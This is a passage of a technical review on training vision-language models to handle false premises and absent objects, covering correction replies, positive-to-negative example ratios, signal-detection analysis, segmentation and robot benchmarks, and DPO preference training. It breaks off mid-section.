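A bare "no" suits "Is there a dog?" and is easy to score automatically, but it makes little sense as a reply to a question about colour. Saying that the question can't be answered is vague, because the same reply would be right if there were a dog but the room were too dark to see its colour. Using this reply for both cases erases Davis's distinction between hidden details and false premises. A model that learns one fixed sentence for every difficult question may also use it for questions that can be answered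 from the image, which is false abstention.

A correction helps most when the user has mistaken a cat for a dog, since they can then ask about the cat. But it adds a second claim about the image, which can be wrong even if the model is right that there is no dog.

### How much of each answer depends on the image

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, it predicts each token of the target answer from the image, the question and the tokens before it. If A_t is token t and A_<t stands for the tokens before it, the information that the image adds about the answer splits into one term per token:

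I(A; V | Q) = Σ_t I(A_t; V | Q, A_<t).

A token adds nothing to this sum if the question and the earlier tokens already determine it. If answers about dogs that are in the picture begin "The dog is" and denials begin "There is no", the model needs the image only to choose between "The" and "There". It can then copy "dog" from the question and "in the picture" from the other denials in the training data. The seven words "There is no dog in the picture" therefore contain one choice that depends on the image, as does a bare "no" or a statement that the question can't be answered.

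If half of the training questions about dogs come with pictures that have no dog, the choice between confirming and denying the dog carries at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, however long the denial is. A correction that names what is there instead can add more. If the picture shows an animal on a sofa that is equally likely to be any of eight kinds, and the question gives no hint which, naming it adds log 8, or about 2.1 nats, on each negative example. To predict the correction, the model has to use the image to identify the animal as well as to tell that there is no dog.

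A longer denial can weaken the training signal. If the training code averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, the one word that depends on the image gets about a seventh of the weight it would have in a bare "no".

These calculations show what lowers the loss, which isn't always what a model learns. In Hu, Zhao and colleagues' 2023 experiment, adding explanations to the target answers greatly reduced wrong denials in one version of InstructBLIP. Another version did well without the explanations, so the benefit of longer answers may depend on the model.

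### False premises repeated over a conversation

*FPCO-Dialog* measures how often existing models correct a user, and whether they keep doing so. Each of its 1,080 photographs comes with ten questions about one visible thing. The first three describe it correctly, and the other seven repeat the same error about its identity, its location or one of its attributes. In one conversation, for example, the user keeps calling a train a bus. The photographs are divided evenly among people, vehicles, animals and food, and among three levels of visual complexity.

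Twenty models answered the questions in order, with the earlier conversation in the input. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each answer corrected the wrong description. The judges received only the answer and both versions of the question, not the image. Their labels matched on 97.3% of the answers, and on a sample of 360 the judges agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

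The table gives the share of false-premise questions on which the models corrected the user:

| Model | Identity | Attribute | Location | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 96.0% | 79.7% | 30.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 64.5% | 31.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 46.4% | 12.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Average of all 20 models | 56% | 41% | 15% | 37% |

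Scores for location are low partly because the error matters little. If the user asks about the drop handlebars of "the gray road bicycle on the right" and the bicycle isn't on the right, a model can still find it and answer. The scores also depend on the exact wording. In a small follow-up with 30 images, three models and new wrong descriptions, the rates were 75% for identity, 73% for attributes and 59% for location. Location was still lowest, but the gap between identity and attributes nearly disappeared.

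*FPCO-Dialog* warns that its correction rate doesn't separate harmless accommodation from failure to notice the error. GPT-5 scored much lower than the older GPT-4o, but it seems unlikely that it is so much worse at telling a train from a bus. It may be answering the question it takes the user to be asking. When a user called a pickup truck a sedan and asked which way it was facing, GPT-5.4, which corrected 29.4% of the false premises, answered "Toward the left". Qwen3.6-Plus corrected the description before giving the same direction. To find out whether GPT-5.4 had noticed the error, one would have to ask it directly whether the vehicle was a sedan, as Wang, Cui and colleagues did with absent lookalikes in PVFH-Bench.

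For ten of the 20 models, the rate of correcting the user fell by more than five percentage points between the first false-premise question in a conversation and the last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 29.9% to 14.0% and GPT-5.4 from 36.8% to 26.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 65%. A model may not repeat a correction it has already made, or it may stay consistent with earlier answers that accepted the premise, but the rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

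Only about 1% of the questions with a correct description received an unneeded correction. But those questions always came first, so they don't test whether a model that has just corrected several errors starts rejecting correct descriptions too.

The most useful finding for training data is that models can correct a false premise and still answer the question. When a user called a dog a cat and asked whether its mouth was slightly open, Qwen3.6-Plus responded that the animal was a dog and then answered yes. This kind of reply is a better training target than a plain denial whenever the user has misdescribed something visible. It doesn't work for an object with no counterpart in the image, because there is nothing to answer about.

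### Pointing, detection and segmentation

In some tasks, the model answers with a point on an object, a box around it (detection) or a mask of its pixels (segmentation) instead of a sentence. If the object is absent, the correct output is empty. A model trained only on objects that are present has never had to produce an empty output.

*Ferret* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early vision-language model with training data for absent targets. The model includes box coordinates in its answers, and its training data include about 95,000 negative examples. Some ask about a randomly chosen kind of object that the image lacks. For others, ChatGPT changed part of a true description to something similar, such as "man" to "woman" or "blue" to "yellow".

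Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2023) showed in *See, Say, and Segment* how badly a segmentation model can do without such examples. They tested LISA, a version of LLaVA fine-tuned for segmentation. It agrees to every request and then outputs a special token that makes a second component draw a mask. When they asked for things that weren't in the image, LISA drew a mask every time.

Their own model, SESAME, first detects whether the described object is in the image. If it isn't, the model replies that it is absent, suggests a correction where it can, and draws no mask. If it is, the model outputs the token and the second component draws the mask.

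For the training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 change one element of a true description, for example changing a man in a green shirt on an elephant to an orangutan in a green shirt. The original description served as the correction. They combined these data with general questions and with requests for random absent objects, which the model was taught to answer with a plain denial. By their sampling ratios, about 7% of the training examples taught a correction and up to 10% taught a plain denial.

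The table gives results on one of their three test sets. The "two-model chain" first asks LLaVA-1.5 whether the target is present and passes the request to LISA only if the answer is yes. Mask overlap is the number of pixels shared by the predicted and correct masks, divided by the number of pixels in either mask, with both counts totalled over the whole test. A predicted mask for an absent object lowers the score because it adds pixels to the second count and none to the first.

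| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Mask overlap, all requests true | Mask overlap, half false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 100% | 0% | 68.0% | 39.6% |
| Two-model chain | 94.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| SESAME | 96.6% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 53.8% |

SESAME lost about three points of positive accuracy and two of mask overlap on true requests, but it rejected two thirds of the false ones. In another test, the requests required some reasoning and the false ones were taken from other images. SESAME rejected 86.5% of these false requests, compared with 7.0% for the chain.

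LISA's 0% also suggests that positive-only training can make a model accept false premises it would otherwise deny. LLaVA-1.5 rejected 58.8% of the false requests before passing any to LISA, and Wu and colleagues conclude that LISA lost this ability during fine-tuning. The comparison isn't exact, because LLaVA-1.5 received a long prompt asking it to check the image carefully, but the difference between 58.8% and zero is hard to attribute to the prompt alone.

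### Corrections that a model can guess

Wu and colleagues also tried training SESAME to correct every false request, without the plain denials. When asked for the left bookshelf in a picture with no bookshelf, this version replied that there was no left bookshelf but there was a right one. GPT-3.5 had often made false descriptions by swapping "left" and "right", so the model could produce the expected correction by swapping them back.

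This is an exception to the earlier calculation, in which naming the cat on the sofa added about 2.1 nats. If the false description reveals the true one, a correction adds no information, even though it mentions an object and sounds as though it were based on the image. Adding plain denials for random objects fixed the bookshelf example. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with only that picture, so it is unclear how common it was. It also didn't disappear completely, because when they asked SESAME for the place where piano players should sit, it suggested a place where "car players should sit".

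Developers could instead make the correction harder to guess by choosing replacements so that the same false description has different corrections for different images. The reply to "the left bookshelf" might then be "the right bookshelf" for one image, "the left cupboard" for another and a plain denial for a third.

GPT-4 gave SESAME's corrections a score of 0.67 for how closely the suggested descriptions matched the true ones. Wu and colleagues say that people or models would find this feedback helpful "up to 67% of the time", but the score doesn't measure how often the feedback was helpful. The two-model chain scored 0.55 on the same test set.

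### SAM 3 and the presence score

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) builds a separate presence check into a segmentation model instead of relying on a language model to report that the object is absent. The model takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and marks every matching object in an image or video. It starts with 200 candidates, each with its own box and score.

Judging whether a candidate is a striped cat can require information from the whole image, while drawing its outline is a local task. To separate the two, SAM 3 calculates one presence score for the image, which all of the candidates share:

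p(candidate matches phrase) = p(candidate matches phrase | phrase is present) × p(phrase is present).

If a candidate's match score is 0.9 but the presence score is 0.1, their product is 0.09. The benchmark ignores predictions scoring below 0.5, so the output is empty. Training teaches the model match scores only from phrases that are present, so an absent phrase directly trains only the presence score. That score is a single yes-or-no decision for the whole image, much like the choice between "The" and "There" in a written denial.

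Carion and colleagues used a pipeline based on Llama, an open language model, to propose hard negative phrases that SAM 3 was likely to detect wrongly. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 that accept images then checked the labels, while people concentrated on the difficult cases. The automatic checks made annotation about five times as fast for phrases with no match in the image. In the resulting high-quality dataset, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs are negative.

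They measured presence decisions with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 if every decision is right and around 0 if the decisions are unrelated to the image. By the usual convention, a model that finds every phrase in every image gets 0, so yes-bias earns no credit here as it does with F1. A separate F1 score measures how well the masks match when the phrase is present, and the main score is 100 times the product of the two. The table shows the effect of adding hard negatives:

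| Hard negatives per image | Presence decisions (MCC) | Masks for present phrases (F1) | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4% | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9% | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4% | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8% | 43.0 |

Hard negatives raise the main score by about half without making the masks worse, and most of the gain comes from the first five per image. The benchmark also contains hard negative phrases, so a test with random absent objects would probably show a smaller gain.

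The presence score mattered far less than the choice of training examples. In a separate set of training runs, adding it raised the MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the F1 for masks from 65.4% to 63.4%, for a net gain of 1.5 points on the main score. However, it was tested on a model that was already much better at deciding what was present.

SAM 3 still makes more presence errors than human annotators. In a later comparison, its MCC was 0.82, against 0.94 for the annotators. Replacing its presence score with one from a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 raised the MCC to 0.86 and the main score from 54.0 to 61.2.

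All the candidates share the presence score, so one wrong "absent" can remove every mask. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that this happens with camouflaged objects. The part of SAM 3 that labels individual pixels locates the object, but a low presence score suppresses the detection. The proposed remedy, UNVEIL, takes its map from the pixel labels and learns separately whether to output that map or "none". Because SAM 3 keeps the two factors separate, a user who already knows that the object is there, for instance when counting, can set the presence score to 1.

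### Robot commands

A robot that accepts a false premise moves when it shouldn't. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, which takes an image and a command and outputs movements for a robot arm. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), teaches the model to reply in words when a command mentions something that isn't there.

They started from LLARVA, an existing model of this kind, and simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or closing a jar. They then wrote two kinds of false command:

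- *Plausible* commands name an object from a related task. When told to close the blue safe in a scene with a jar, the model should say that it doesn't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar.
- *Absurd* commands name something that could not belong in the scene. When told to "open the top elephant", the model should say that it can't find an elephant and end the interaction.

The training set had 800 episodes for each task. About 20% of the episodes had absurd commands, and about 65% had plausible false commands in 10% of their steps. For true commands, the target output was the correct movement and the path of the robot's hand. The model learned both replies and movements with the same next-token loss, and its image and text encoders stayed fixed.

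Hsieh and colleagues ran 25 episodes of each of nine tasks. For plausible false commands, the model had to both reject the wrong object and identify the right one.

| Task | LLARVA, true commands completed | IVA, true commands completed | IVA, plausible false commands detected | IVA, absurd commands detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off grill | 4% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 40% | 32% | 100% | 80% |
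| Push buttons | 32% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Put money in safe | 40% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach and drag | 44% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Slide block | 88% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep to dustpan | 60% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn tap | 40% | 32% | 100% | 80% |
| Close jar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 38.7% | 42.7% | 100% | 95.6% |

LLARVA detected none of the false commands, as expected for a model trained only to move. The averages in the last row come from the nine tasks. Hsieh and colleagues report 97.78% for absurd commands, but that figure is the average over both kinds of false command.

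Learning to reject false commands didn't reduce the average success rate on true ones. Success rose on some tasks and fell on others, but each task had only 25 episodes, so a single episode changes a task's rate by four percentage points. The average is still reassuring, because wrongly refusing many true commands would have lowered it.

The overall success rate averages the share of true commands completed and the share of false commands detected. It is less informative because a robot that refused every command would score 50%. IVA scores about 70% overall and LLARVA 19%. On closing jars, IVA scores 50% because it detects every false command but never closes a jar.

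The wording of the commands may also partly explain the near-perfect detection. Elephants presumably never appear in a true command, so the model could reject any command that mentions one without looking at the scene. Plausible commands are harder, since one of the nine tasks does include a safe. But in that task the robot puts money in the safe, and no task involves closing one, so a model could learn which combinations of verb and object are valid. Ruling this out would require commands that are true in one scene and false in another, such as "open the drawer" given with and without the drawer present.

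## The ratio of positive to negative examples

Whatever reply they teach, developers also have to decide how many negative instructions to include. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on versions of LRV-Instruction with different ratios of positive to negative instructions. They told the resulting models to answer yes or no and measured accuracy on their own test set:

| Positive : negative in training | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy |
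|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 2:1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1:1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1:2 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| All negative | 0.10 | 0.98 |

A model trained only on positive instructions accepts nearly every false instruction, while one trained only on negative instructions rejects nine out of ten true ones. Adding the first negatives lowers positive accuracy the least. Raising their share from zero to a third of the data lowers it by two points and raises negative accuracy by 45. Liu and colleagues write that the 1:1 mixture performs best on both kinds of instruction. It has the best average, but other mixtures beat it on each kind alone.

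Chan and colleagues attribute yes-bias to attention to the system prompt, and they call earlier explanations based on imbalanced training data "tentative". The ratio experiment is the most direct evidence for the imbalance explanation because it varies the balance itself, but it covers only one dataset and only yes/no answers.

### How the ratio changes the answer

For a yes/no question about an object, Bayes' rule gives the odds of yes in a model with the lowest possible loss:

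log [P(yes) / P(no)] = log [P(image | present) / P(image | absent)] + log [P(present) / P(absent)].

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image, and the second is the log odds of a positive example in training. Suppose a dark shape under the park bench is three times as likely to appear in a photograph with a dog as in one without.

| Positive : negative in training | Odds of yes after seeing the image | Probability of yes |
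|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 6:1 | 0.86 |
| 1:1 | 3:1 | 0.75 |
| 1:2 | 3:2 | 0.60 |
| 1:4 | 3:4 | 0.43 |

At a 1:4 ratio of positive to negative examples, the more likely answer for the same photograph becomes no. With only positive examples, the prior odds of yes are infinite, and no evidence can outweigh them. The ratio matters much less for clear images. If the evidence for a dog is 1,000:1, the odds at 1:4 are still 250:1 in favour of yes.

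### Did the negatives only make the model say no more often?

The formula describes a change of bias, in which the model sees as well as before but needs more evidence to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this bias from the ability to tell the two cases apart. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, a 2026 benchmark, uses it on questions about whether two photographs show the same animal. It requires two numbers, the hit rate H, which is positive accuracy, and the false-alarm rate F, which is one minus negative accuracy. Then

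d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell true from false, and higher values mean that it can do so better. A negative c means that it leans towards yes. The next table applies the formulas to Liu and colleagues' results. The last column shows the accuracy each model would have, on both kinds of instruction, if it leaned neither way.

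| Positive : negative in training | d′ | c | Accuracy without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0.24 | −1.76 | 55% |
| 2:1 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 79% |
| 1:1 | 2.44 | −0.18 | 89% |
| 1:2 | 2.21 | −0.02 | 87% |
| All negative | 0.77 | 1.67 | 65% |

The model's d′ rose tenfold between the all-positive and 1:1 mixtures, then fell as the share of positives shrank further. If the negatives had only made the model more likely to say no, c would have risen and d′ would have stayed the same. The model needed both kinds of example to learn the difference between them. The drop from 2.44 to 2.21 may be chance, though, because sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size if the 1,000 test instructions divide about evenly between positive and negative.

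These values assume that the model's internal evidence varies equally for true and false instructions, which is not exactly right. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, a 2026 audit, includes an experiment that lowers the score for yes across all questions. This adds no information about the image, so d′ would stay the same if the assumption held, but d′ calculated from the published precision and recall rises from 1.95 to 2.14. Adjusting the all-positive model to reject 85% of false instructions, as the 1:1 model does, would lower its positive accuracy to 21% under the equal-variance assumption, or to 71% under the milder trade-off in the audit. The 1:1 model's positive accuracy is 92%, so on either calculation the negatives did more than shift its answers towards no.

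Telling a model the odds has a different effect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of them were. Changing the stated percentage moved c by 1.19 on average. In the 14 comparisons where the models didn't give nearly the same answer every time, d′ moved by only 0.10. The contrast with Liu and colleagues' table is large, although these models were text-only and the odds came from a prompt rather than from training.

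A higher d′ shows only that the model's answers better distinguish true instructions from false ones. The model might do this from the instruction's wording alone, without using the image.

### Why an equal total is not enough

The odds in the formula depend on the question as well as on the dataset. Suppose a training set has 1,000 yes/no questions about three objects, and exactly half of the answers are yes:

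| Object | Answer yes | Answer no | Probability of yes with 3:1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 400 | 100 | 0.92 |
| Microwave | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Giraffe | 0 | 300 | 0 |

A model that receives no images can always answer yes about chairs, always answer no about giraffes and guess about microwaves. It will answer no even when a giraffe is in plain view, but it still gets 80% of the questions right. Its d′ is about 1.8, which is higher than that of the model Liu and colleagues trained at a 2:1 ratio.

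A model can infer the answer just as easily from an instruction's phrasing. GPT-4 wrote LRV-Instruction's negative instructions from separate prompts, so they may differ in style from the positive ones. If they do, part of the increase in d′ could come from the model recognising that style, since the test instructions have the same origin.

Chodavarapu may have found the same problem in multiple-choice training. He trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on spatial questions whose correct answer was always "left" or "right", while "above" and "below" appeared only as wrong options. On new questions that offered a choice between "above" and "below", accuracy rose from 65.4% to 78.8%. On questions in the training format, where the wrong options could include "left" and "right", it fell from 46.3% to 41.5%. Chodavarapu suggests that the model had learned to reject words it had seen only as wrong options. He didn't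 test this directly, and the drop was two of 41 questions, but the lack of any gain in the training format is what one would expect if he is right.

Developers can balance the data in several ways:

| What they balance | Rule | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Each object has as many yes as no answers | The phrasing |
| Template | Each phrasing has as many yes as no answers | The object |
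| Question across two images | The same question is true of one image and false of the other | Features of the image, such as blur or traces of editing |
| Image across two questions | Each image has one true and one false instruction | The object or the phrasing |

Even when objects and templates are each balanced separately, a question's wording can still give away the answer. Suppose "Is there a giraffe?" always has the answer yes and "Can you see a giraffe?" always has the answer no, and the reverse holds for zebras. Each animal and each phrasing is then balanced, but the two together determine the answer. Pairing images as in VQA v2 avoids this, because a model can't predict from a question's text which image comes with it. Pairing requires a picture of a giraffe for every giraffe question, which may be why developers often use rare objects only as negatives.

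Combining the last two rules prevents a model from using either the text alone or the image alone as a shortcut. Suppose one kitchen has a kettle but no microwave, another has a microwave but no kettle, and questions about both objects are paired with both images. Each question then has one yes and one no, and so does each image. Each of Qi and Wang's question pairs shares one image, so it is half of such a set of four.

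If the ratio of positive to negative examples is the same for every question, the text doesn't reveal whether to answer or decline, even when the ratio isn't 1:1. Ahmed and colleagues pair each training question with four images: the proper one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. The model should answer only when shown the proper image, so three quarters of the examples are refusals, but the question never reveals which. This training cut the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.7% to 6.1%. In a control, the model instead learned to decline unanswerable questions about the proper images, so the refusal depended on the question, and its mirage rate was 77.3%. The control was also at a disadvantage on this test because its training included no blank or wrong images.

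### Testing with the question alone

A direct way to look for shortcuts is to give a model the questions without the pictures. Chodavarapu did this before and after fine-tuning by replacing each image with a plain grey one:

| Model | With image, before → after | Grey image, before → after | Contribution of the image, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% | 9.3 → 6.5 points |
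| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 14.0 → 17.2 points |

Both models improved in the first column, but LLaVA-1.5 improved more without the image than with it, so it had mostly learned about the questions. Some of the answers were easy to guess. On a set of 500 questions about parts and wholes, such as whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man, six models scored between 66% and 95% with a grey image, compared with 33% for random guessing.

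A grey image has a drawback for questions about absent objects, because a model that looks for a dog in it, for example, will correctly answer no. Chodavarapu saw this with counting questions from another benchmark. When the image was blank, the original models answered "0" to between 32% and 99% of the questions.

Training a separate model on the text alone avoids the problem. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends this for benchmarks, and it would work equally well on training data. The method divides the questions into parts, trains a language model on all but one part, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been tested. This raised the accuracy of a Qwen2-7B model without images by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, both of which use template questions. The method also scores how predictable each question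 is, so developers can remove or rewrite the most predictable ones. After one such revision of VSI-Bench, a fine-tuned model's score without images fell from 44.7 to 32.0.

For balanced yes/no data, the text-only model should get about 50% right, with an average loss near 0.69 nats. If the same question appears with two images and opposite answers, both copies have to go into the training set or both into the test set. Otherwise the model learns "yes" from one copy and gets the other wrong, which makes the data look cleaner than they are.

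*LookAnything*, a 2026 paper on a model that works out where people in a picture are looking, reports a similar check of the model's training data. A copy trained on questions and options with the images masked scored 0.269 on one multiple-choice task and 0.494 on another, compared with 0.863 and 0.924 for the full model. However, the masked copy received images during the test, and this unfamiliar input may have kept it from using what it had learned from the text. Leaving the images out of both training and testing would be a stricter check.

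When a model is tested only once without images, lucky guesses can also look like a shortcut. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on a benchmark of 522 visual tasks and 6.6% without the images or videos. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only four all three times. Most of its successes were therefore guesses, often on questions with two possible answers.

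### Negatives within the whole training mixture

A 1:1 ratio of positive to negative yes/no questions doesn't make the whole mixture balanced, because the mixture usually also includes captions, conversations and text to read. If developers add 20,000 balanced yes/no questions to 600,000 positive instructions of other kinds, fewer than 2% of the examples are negative. That may be enough to correct the model's answers to "Is there a dog?", because the model can learn different odds of a "no" for each kind of question. But the mixture would still have no examples of "What colour is the dog?" asked about an image without a dog. It is therefore more useful to measure the ratio within each form of instruction.

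The share of negative examples varies widely across published mixtures. Up to about 17% of the training examples for SESAME, the segmentation model by Wu and colleagues, contained a false request. Questions with a false detail made up about a third of Qi and Wang's mixture of question pairs and general instructions. The high-quality data for SAM 3, by Carion and colleagues, are 88.5% negative.

So many negatives may make a model report absence too readily when it is unsure. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* tests this model on seven tasks outside its usual range, including finding camouflaged objects. The model correctly returned nothing for 99.6% of absent targets, but gave an answer for only 35.9% of present ones. After fine-tuning on the tasks, these figures were 86.7% and 98.2%. The formula predicts the original result when evidence is weak and the odds are heavily against presence, but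 unfamiliar targets could also have caused it without the lopsided ratio.

Training on other material can also undo the balance. Chodavarapu's training questions never ask whether an object exists, yet training on them made LLaVA-1.5 answer yes more often on adversarial POPE. Its bias c went from 0.27 to −0.41 and its sensitivity d′ from 1.88 to 1.60, calculated from the published accuracy and yes share, so most of the change was in bias. Training on the correct answers alone raised the share of yes answers nearly as much, so the loss terms for the wrong options weren't the main cause. This is a reason to keep some negatives in every later stage of training.

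The best share of negative examples is less clear. *FairReason* (2025) varies the share of examples meant to reduce social bias in a mixture that otherwise trains reasoning, and finds the best balance at around 20%. Above that, bias scores improved little while reasoning declined faster. Social bias is a different problem from absent objects, so this figure is at most a starting point for experiments.

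### When most premises are true

People usually ask about things that are in the picture. Suppose 5% of the instructions in real use are false. If the models in the ratio experiment kept their accuracies, they would make these errors in 10,000 instructions:

| Positive : negative in training | True instructions denied | False instructions accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 285 | 475 | 760 |
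| 2:1 | 475 | 250 | 725 |
| 1:1 | 760 | 75 | 835 |
| 1:2 | 1,235 | 70 | 1,305 |

The 1:1 model makes more errors than even the model trained without negatives, and about two thirds of its denials are wrong. It makes fewer errors than the 2:1 model only when more than about 8% of instructions are false. But if accepting a false premise is at least 1.7 times as bad as denying a true one, the 1:1 model is the better choice even when only 5% are false. A blind user, who can't check the answer against the picture, might well weigh the errors that way.

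The share of real questions that have false premises also varies by application. More than a quarter of the questions that blind people asked in VizWiz were unanswerable, although often because of a poor photograph rather than a false premise.

Developers can train at 1:1, where d′ was highest, and adjust the bias afterwards. By the formula, going from 1:1 to a setting with 19 true instructions for every false one requires adding log 19, or about 2.9, to the score for yes. Ahmed and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the first token of a refusal. In one training run, this reduced refusals of answerable questions from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

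Such an adjustment may be necessary at any ratio. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with the same recipe, and the resulting versions declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of answerable questions. Two versions differed by 8.1 points in mirage rate, but by at most 2.7 once they declined equally often. The versions could tell answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well, but their tendency to decline depended largely on chance.

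### Ratios on newer models

*RSHallu* (2026) repeats part of Liu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2-VL and satellite and aerial images. Its developers expected true premises to predominate in real use and doubted that 1:1 would be best. They kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the ratio:

| Positive : negative in training | Answers without hallucination, all questions | Answers without hallucination, object existence |
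|---|---|---|
| 6:9 | 76.4% | 87.8% |
| 7:8 | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 1:1 | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| 8:7 | 76.4% | 87.0% |

The 1:1 mixture scored highest, but by less than a point. The existence scores dip at 7:8 and recover at 6:9, which looks more like noise than an effect of the ratio. A large effect was unlikely over such a narrow range. Going from 6:9 to 8:7 changes the log odds by 0.54, compared with 1.39 for going from 1:2 to 2:1, so only answers that were already close would change.

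Ahmed and colleagues also varied the proportions of proper, blank and wrong images in training, as well as the wording of the refusals. Neither change moved the mirage rate by more than five points. Leaving out one kind of image had a much larger effect. A model trained without wrong images declined every question with a blank image but still answered 91.6% of the questions with a wrong image.

Extreme ratios still matter for a newer model. In *FINER*, training InternVL-3.5-8B by imitation on negative questions alone lowered its accuracy on POPE's corrected labels from 91.5% to 69.1%, while training on both positive and negative questions gave 92.2%. Preference training on negatives alone did not cause a comparable drop.

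None of these experiments tests the full range of ratios, from all positive to all negative, on a current model. They give no reason to prefer another ratio to 1:1 for yes/no questions, but they suggest that small departures from 1:1 matter less than which questions and images the negative examples cover.

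## Imitation and preference training on negative questions

In its experiments with the ratio, LRV-Instruction trained models by *imitation* (supervised fine-tuning), in which a model learns to reproduce one written answer per question. *Preference training* uses two answers per question and trains the model to make one more likely and the other less likely.

Suppose the kitchen photograph shows a steel kettle with a black handle, and the question is "Does this image show a steel kettle with a red handle?". The two answers might be:

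- Accepted: "No, but this image shows a steel kettle with a black handle."
- Rejected: "Yes, this image shows a steel kettle with a red handle."

Imitation uses only the accepted answer and raises its probability. The wrong "Yes" becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Preference training also uses the wrong answer and directly trains the model against it.

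### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with a single loss. For an image x, a question q, an accepted answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, let

Δ_θ = log π_θ(a⁺ | x, q) − log π_θ(a⁻ | x, q),

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer. Δ_ref is the same difference for a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref))],

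where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant, often 0.1, that scales the difference.

Suppose the original model gives the wrong answer about the kettle 20 times the probability of the denial, so Δ_ref is about −3. At the start of training, Δ_θ equals Δ_ref and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises Δ_θ to 2, the denial is about seven times as likely as the wrong answer, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or 0.47.

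The DPO loss measures change from the model's starting point, so it doesn't depend on whether the model was right to begin with. Under imitation, the gradient for the missing microwave was 80 times as large as for the giraffe. Under DPO with one-word answers, both questions start with the same gradient, β/2, so easy negatives initially push the model towards "no" as strongly as difficult ones do.

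The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities, so it can fall while the accepted answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log probability falls faster.

### FINER's questions

In *FINER*, Xiao and colleagues apply DPO to questions in which one detail is false and the rest are true. They first tested InternVL-3.5-14B on yes/no questions at seven levels of detail, each with one false element. On one set of images, accuracy fell from about 80% at the simplest level to about 20% at the most detailed. On another, it fell from about 58% to 15%.

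Their benchmarks have four kinds of question, each with a true and a false version:

| Kind | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects | Can you see a cat and a door frame? | Can you see a cat and a pillar? |
| Several attributes | Can you see a kettle with a black handle and a glass lid? | Can you see a kettle with a red handle and a glass lid? |
| Several relations | Can you see a dog under the table and beside the chair? | Can you see a dog under the table and behind the chair? |
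| "What" question | What is the dog with brown fur standing under? | What is the dog with yellow fur standing under? |

Every question has five options. For the first three kinds, one option is "yes" and the other four are "no" followed by what is there instead, so the model also has to pick the right correction. For "what" questions, four options name an object and the fifth corrects the description of the dog's fur. If the question describes the fur wrongly, "the table" counts as an error even though the dog is under a table.

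FINER-CompreCap uses 560 images with human-annotated objects, attributes and relations. FINER-DOCCI uses 5,000 images with long human captions, from which Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the same information. Language models then wrote four false replacements for each item. To catch replacements that were actually true of the image, Xiao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B pick the true item out of the five. When it confidently picked a replacement, such as "ground" instead of "wall" in a picture that showed both, they generated a new one. This also discards some valid hard negatives, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B is sometimes confidently wrong.

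A model gets credit only if it answers both versions of a question correctly. A model that always answers yes or always answers no therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 4%. People scored between 90% and 97.5% on a small sample.

### Four answers for each pair of questions

For the training data, a language model called Phi-4-14B read long image captions, extracted true phrases and changed one detail in each. Xiao and colleagues describe no check of these changes against the images, so some of the accepted denials may be wrong. Each pair of phrases gives two questions and four answers:

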